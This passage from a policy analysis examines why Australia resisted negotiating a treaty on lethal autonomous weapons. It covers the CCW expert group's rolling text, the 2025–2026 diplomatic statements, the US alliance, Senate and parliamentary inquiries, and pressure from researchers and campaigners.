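The GGE had meanwhile produced its own text. In 2023 the CCW's parties told it to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. From 2024 the Dutch chair revised these elements from session to session in a draft that delegates called the rolling text. The draft would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the design and use of others, and it includes the idea of "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

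By 18 December 2025 the Group had provisionally agreed on a description of the weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, which is fairly close to the definition in the draft articles. The agreement was conditional, since no part of the text was final until all of it was agreed, and a working description is easier to accept than a legal definition. Still, the Group had made a lot of progress on the first of Australia's 2018 reasons for not supporting a ban, and had made it while drafting, much as Gro Nystuen had predicted.

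In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement for 42 states, comprising 39 CCW parties and three observers. In Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), the states called the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and said they were ready to negotiate on it. Australia did not join the statement then or in November, when Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) resubmitted it as a working paper for 44 states.

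The 42 states proposed to negotiate "within the CCW", so Australia's objection to a parallel forum cannot explain why it did not join them. Australia had spoken for 20 states in May, and nine of them, including France, Germany, Italy and Sweden, joined Brazil's statement four months later. These nine shared Australia's preference for the GGE and thought it was time for the Group to start negotiating.

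Not signing a statement is weaker evidence of opposition than speaking against it, since a government may not sign because of wording or timing. But Australia had opposed treaty negotiations in writing the year before, and its November 2025 paper does not mention a change of position.

### How far does the alliance explain Australia's choice?

Australia and the United States wrote both papers together, and the second used the Pentagon's definition. None of the eleven governments that sponsored the 2025 version of the draft articles joined Brazil's statement.

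Australia may have found partners who already agreed with it, rather than adopting an American view. It had called existing law sufficient in 2016 and presented its system of control in 2019, years before the joint papers. The alliance does give Australia reasons to avoid a treaty that the United States would not join, because Australia depends on the United States for its security and wants its forces to be able to fight alongside American ones. But neither joint paper gives the alliance as a reason. The overlap between the 2022 good practices and the Australian procedures fits either explanation, because the American military also relies on reviews, testing and orders.

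In November 2021 New Zealand's government, unlike Australia's, announced that it would work for new international law to ban some autonomous weapons and control others. In 2022, while Australia was promoting its principles, New Zealand and 22 other delegations told the GGE in a paper they were deeply disappointed that the Group had not recommended a framework of rules in 2021. New Zealand also joined both of the 2025 statements that Australia did not join.

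New Zealand supports a treaty even though it shares intelligence with the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, so close ties to the United States do not rule out such support. But New Zealand is an imperfect test of the alliance's influence. The United States suspended its security guarantee to New Zealand in the 1980s in a dispute over nuclear ships, and their relationship has been looser than Australia's since then. We would therefore expect New Zealand's position to differ from Australia's if the alliance does explain Australia's.

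NATO is a better comparison. Sixteen of its members joined Brazil's statement in September 2025, including France and Germany, which have large arms industries and partly depend on American protection. American allies could clearly support negotiations. Australia also voted for that year's General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which the United States voted against, although this committed Australia to very little.

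The US alliance probably made Australia's position easier to hold and to put into a joint text. Whether Australia would have supported a treaty without the alliance is a matter of speculation. Showing that the alliance was decisive would take evidence such as a cabinet paper or diplomatic cable in which officials accepted the case for a treaty but opposed one for Washington's sake.

### The 2026 Review Conference

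At the GGE's March 2026 session, only five countries spoke more often than Australia, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By September, 76 states had backed negotiations on the Group's text. The Group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript, so Australia did not block it. On 29 October, five states voted against a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Australia was not among them; they were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). In November, the CCW's Review Conference gave the GGE two years to develop an instrument. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel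 were opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument because some governments would not accept the word "negotiate", the conference's president told AFP in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). They left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

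## Did pressure at home change the policy?

In 2015 a committee of Australian senators recommended international regulation of autonomous weapons. A year later, Australia's diplomats said in Geneva that existing law was sufficient. Over the next decade, researchers, campaigners and some members of parliament asked for new rules. By the end of 2025 Australia still had not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

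### The 2015 Senate inquiry

The senators were studying drones and other unmanned vehicles for the ADF. In conclusions published by the Parliament of Australia, they recommended that the ADF acquire armed ones when it needed them.

They accepted that an advanced autonomous weapon might one day comply with IHL better than a stressed combat pilot. Until there was enough evidence of that, they wanted "appropriate" regulation, and they were "not convinced" that existing law should be the only regulation. They thought the most likely way to add to it was an additional protocol to the CCW, like the one on blinding lasers. In Recommendation 7, they asked the government to support international efforts to establish a regulatory regime, and in Recommendation 8, they asked the ADF to review its own policies on autonomous weapons.

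The committee wrote that a separate regime "may be required in the future" and expected regulation to take a long time. The government could therefore attend every meeting in Geneva, oppose every proposal for a treaty and still say that it was supporting international efforts.

By March 2016 the government had responded to the inquiry, promising to explain armed drones better to the public. Its diplomats' statements are a better guide to its view of Recommendation 7. In April they said existing IHL was sufficient, which the senators had doubted. In December they called a ban premature, though the senators had not asked for one.

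An article from the Australian Army's research centre, *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, disagreed with the senators at the time. It argued that existing law was clearly sufficient, because commanders already exercise judgement when they decide to use a weapon, and that Australia should not bind itself to limits that would hold back the technology. But it also saw a use for a treaty on human control, which would give all armed forces "a level playing field" by holding them to the same standard.

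### Toby Walsh and the researchers' letters

Toby Walsh, who criticised Australia's position in 2016, is a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales (UNSW). He helped organise a 2015 open letter calling for a ban, which thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed, according to UNSW. In August 2017, 137 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, sent the United Nations a similar warning.

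Walsh then organised a letter to his own government. A group of 122 academics who worked on AI and robotics in Australia addressed *An International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2017) to Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull on 2 November 2017. They asked him to make Australia the 20th country to support a ban, announce this at the CCW meetings that month, and work with other states on a new agreement. Hundreds of Canadian experts sent their prime minister a similar letter at the same time.

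The Australians' main claim was that weapons removing meaningful human control from choosing targets and using lethal force "sit on the wrong side of a clear moral line". The signatories' expertise in what machines could do gave them no special authority on where that line lies. Someone who thinks the outcome for civilians is what matters, as Ronald Arkin did, could agree with them on all the technical facts and still reject their moral claim.

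Walsh added two practical arguments in The Conversation. First, he worried about "stupid AI". He wrote that armed forces could soon replace the pilot of a Predator drone with a computer, but that computers could not yet make life-or-death decisions correctly. Second, he worried that more capable weapons would destabilise relations between countries and become weapons of mass destruction, because one programmer could control a whole army.

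The first argument was about the machines of 2017 and weakens as the technology improves, so by itself it supports a moratorium better than a permanent ban. The second gets stronger as the technology improves, so together they cover both the near and the distant future. But the second argument depends on the weapons being used in large numbers. A single drone that chooses its own targets isn't a weapon of mass destruction, and a limit on large swarms might address this concern without a ban on every autonomous weapon.

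Walsh also pointed out that states had banned chemical and biological weapons and were in the process of banning nuclear ones. The nuclear example was unlikely to persuade Australia, which had stayed out of the negotiations for that year's nuclear ban treaty.

Foreign minister Julie Bishop replied for the government that it was premature to support a pre-emptive ban, according to UNSW's *Open Letter to PM of Australia*. She promised that Australia would stay active in the talks, review new weapons under Article 36, and always have "human interaction" with autonomous weapons.

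The last promise committed Australia to very little, although it sounds like a concession. Caldwell (2020), in *Australia out of the loop*, objected that "human interaction" does not ensure human control over lethal force. She was right about the wording, since an operator who launches a loitering munition and walks away has interacted with it. The promise was also not much of a change, because Defence had already told the 2015 inquiry that a trained operator would "remain responsible" for any use of lethal force.

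When asked about autonomous weapons at a Senate hearing in October 2019, General Angus Campbell, the chief of the Defence Force, said there was "no one answer" to where the human is in such a system, and that there never would be. Walsh told SBS in 2020 that Australia had often led the way in arms control but was "dragging our heels" on this subject.

### SafeGround and Human Rights Watch

SafeGround, the non-profit that published Caldwell's report, coordinates the Australian branch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In 2020 it wanted a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. Its *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025) calls for a treaty that would create a general duty to keep meaningful human control, ban weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and regulate the rest. Such a treaty could still allow a ship's gun that shoots down missiles.

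The more moderate request also failed. In August 2021 Josh Wilson, a Labor member of parliament, asked Defence about its position. McNabb (2021), in *Australia's Position on Autonomous Weapons Inadequate; Time for Clearer Policy*, quotes Defence's reply that it was premature to try to ban the weapons "or to otherwise agree on a new legal framework". Australia had earlier objected to a ban, and now it objected to any new law.

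Human Rights Watch (2024) appealed to Australia's record of helping to bring about the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, which it still supports with money and diplomacy. The organisation blamed the change since then on a "narrow national security approach", and contrasted that record with rising defence spending and AUKUS, Australia's security partnership with the United States and Britain. Amnesty International's *Amnesty Calls on Australia to Support a Ban on Killer Robots* similarly contrasted Australia's funding of increasingly autonomous weapons with its opposition to a treaty.

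Caldwell went further and claimed that the investment explained Australia's position in the talks. In 2017 Defence launched a research centre called Trusted Autonomous Systems, with A$50 million for its first seven years. One of its projects, worth A$9 million, tried to build ethics and law into the programming of autonomous weapons. Caldwell argued that the government insisted on "keeping the door open" because it hoped this would work.

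She may be right about the hope, but the centre can't have produced the position, because Australia had called existing law sufficient the year before. A government that already wanted to keep its options open would have good reason to fund such research. But Defence was interested in autonomy before the centre existed, and that interest could have influenced both the research and the diplomacy.

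The best evidence for industry's influence is a meeting reported by the technology magazine Computerworld. Foreign ministry officials attended, as did arms manufacturers including BAE Systems, Thales and Boeing's research arm. Computerworld quoted the meeting's aim as "to ensure a uniform position on how autonomous weapons and systems should be regulated". The companies had a chance to influence officials, but to show that they succeeded, we would need to know what they asked for and whether the officials changed anything as a result.

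Campaigners have also had trouble finding out what Australia exports. In April 2023 the government received written questions about exports by Australian arms companies and by projects of the research centre. Declassified Australia's *Killing by Algorithm* (2023) reports that the reply on behalf of the defence minister did not confirm whether there were any, and cited the lack of a widely agreed definition. Australia had already given that as a reason to put off a treaty.

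### What the money buys

Headlines such as *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban* make the conflict of interest look simple. The sums are certainly large. According to Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*, the government has committed more than A$10 billion to uncrewed and autonomous systems. Its largest projects include:

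- A$2.45 billion for four Tritons, which are remotely piloted patrol aircraft
- A$1.7 billion for a fleet of Ghost Sharks, long-range underwater vehicles that can gather intelligence and strike targets
- a further A$1.4 billion, announced in December 2025, for the first operational Ghost Bats, which are uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters.

An aircraft that flies itself doesn't necessarily choose what to attack. People fly the Triton from the ground. Air Vice-Marshal Nicholas Hogan told the parliamentary inquiry that the Ghost Bat is semi-autonomous and that "we always have a person in control of it". If a person still controls it when it carries weapons, a treaty requiring meaningful human control might not affect it much. The Ghost Shark is a harder case because radio travels poorly under water, so an operator may be unable to supervise an attack.

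Australia's stake in autonomous weapons is the option to later let some of its uncrewed vehicles choose targets. The published figures don't include the value of that option, so the total budget for uncrewed vehicles doesn't measure Australia's stake.

### The case from defence analysts

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that Defence partly funds, says the ADF wants autonomous systems because Australia has a small workforce and plans to deter attackers by denying them access to its region. ASPI's *Aligning for advantage* (2025) argues that the ADF needs many more platforms, that crewed ones would cost too much, and that autonomous systems can supply the numbers quickly. Mick Ryan, a retired major general, told the parliamentary inquiry that Australia might need hundreds of thousands of short-range drones in a war.

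Those numbers are a good argument for some kind of autonomy, since Australia could not find a pilot for every drone, but a weaker one against a treaty. ASPI itself advised an earlier inquiry to keep humans "in" or "on" the loop for lethal weapons, meaning that a person either approves each attack or supervises and can stop it. Many weapons with that kind of human control could be lawful under the treaty SafeGround wants. Unsupervised weapons are needed mainly when an enemy jams the radio link or when there are too many drones for anyone to follow.

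The analysts also worry that rivals would ignore the rules. RAND Australia, a research organisation, addressed a version of this concern in evidence that appears in Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*. RAND said Defence's leaders should keep disregarding the easily made argument that a commitment to ethics and IHL puts the ADF at a disadvantage against less scrupulous opponents. RAND also thought Australia had a duty to protect its troops from the "moral injury" of serving beside a machine that killed the wrong people. SafeGround cites a survey in which Australian cadets became less willing to deploy with autonomous systems as human control decreased.

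But RAND was arguing for obeying existing law, while a treaty would add new limits. A country could reasonably accept that argument and still refuse to give up a useful weapon that its rivals might keep.

This problem is worse because compliance is hard to verify. A drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that doesn't may differ only in their software, so inspectors could count every drone in a warehouse without learning what each is allowed to do. Australia might not discover that a rival had cheated until a war began. This is a drawback of a treaty, but a smaller one if Australia intends to keep people in control anyway, because it would give up only the option of copying a rival that removed human control.

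Some defence writers also want clearer limits at home. *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026), an article on ASPI's commentary site The Strategist, noted that Australia planned to invest about A$425 billion in military capability by 2035–36, with AI in almost every part of the defence budget. It proposed thresholds that would slow AI-assisted decisions at points where a conflict might escalate, and tools whose advice people could audit afterwards.

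### Parliament's later inquiries

In 2024 a parliamentary subcommittee on defence reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the senators of 2015. Autonomous weapons and AI were one of five subjects in the Parliament of Australia's *Inquiry into the Department of Defence Annual Report 2022-23* (2024), alongside aid to Ukraine and the military health system.

The Australian Human Rights Commission told the subcommittee that existing law was inadequate, while the legal scholar Rain Liivoja considered it a sufficient foundation. The subcommittee wrote that the evidence for Liivoja's view had persuaded it. It answered one of the Commission's objections, that no individual might be liable for a machine's crimes, by saying that the state would still be responsible. But it did not address the claim that AI could never weigh civilian lives against military advantage, or Liivoja's qualification that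 many of the rules may need "renewed interpretation". The senators had wanted Australia to advocate regulation, but the subcommittee only wanted Defence to keep up with any regulation that emerged.

The two inquiries had different members, so nobody necessarily changed their mind. Alex Gallacher, who chaired the 2015 committee, was a Labor senator while the conservative Coalition governed. Brendan O'Connor, the chair in 2024, belonged to the governing Labor party. Having a chair from the governing party may have made the second inquiry's members less inclined to challenge official policy, but we can't tell from their report.

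The follow-up report of early 2026 was mostly about buying and manufacturing drones. The committee acknowledged it had received "limited evidence" on how Defence ensures it complies with international policy, but was satisfied that the ADF was complying with its international and domestic requirements. The committee asked the government to ensure that its regulation of autonomous systems was "fit for purpose" and had due regard for IHL (Recommendation 19), but did not ask for a treaty.

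### Requests and outcomes

| Who asked | Request | What Australia did |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee, 2015 | Support efforts towards an international regulatory regime | Stayed in the talks and co-wrote non-binding texts, but opposed treaty negotiations in 2024 |
| Senate committee, 2015 | Review the ADF's policies on autonomous weapons | Published a policy on all of Defence's AI in 2026 |
| 122 researchers, 2017 | Announce support for a ban that month | Called a ban premature that month |
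| Human Rights Watch, 2024, and SafeGround, 2025 | Support a treaty | Voted for General Assembly resolutions, but did not join the states ready to negotiate |
| SafeGround, 2025 | Rule out fully autonomous weapons | Did not reserve any targeting decision for a person in the 2026 policy |

The General Assembly votes committed Australia to little, so they are weak evidence that campaigners had any influence. SafeGround says Australia was among the states that had tried to narrow the 2024 resolution. If so, its vote for the final text was even less of a concession.

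A change of government made no visible difference either. In 2021 two other Labor members of parliament joined Wilson in questioning the policy. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Australia is Lagging in its Approach to Autonomous Weapons*, Andrew Leigh called the government's approach "somewhat opaque", and Maria Vamvakinou wanted Australia to support legally binding rules. Labor won the election in May 2022, but Australia kept opposing treaty negotiations. The policy evidently had support in both major parties, which made it much harder for a few members of parliament or a letter from academics to change it.

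Defence's 2026 policy comes closest to meeting a request from the critics. The senators had wanted a review, and researchers at the University of Queensland told the 2024 inquiry that Defence's approach to AI had been "confused and convoluted". But Defence told the same inquiry that it was basing its policy on Australia's general AI ethics framework, the rules of Australia's signals intelligence agency, and the policies of Britain and the United States. Criticism at home may have made the work more urgent, but Defence named only government sources.
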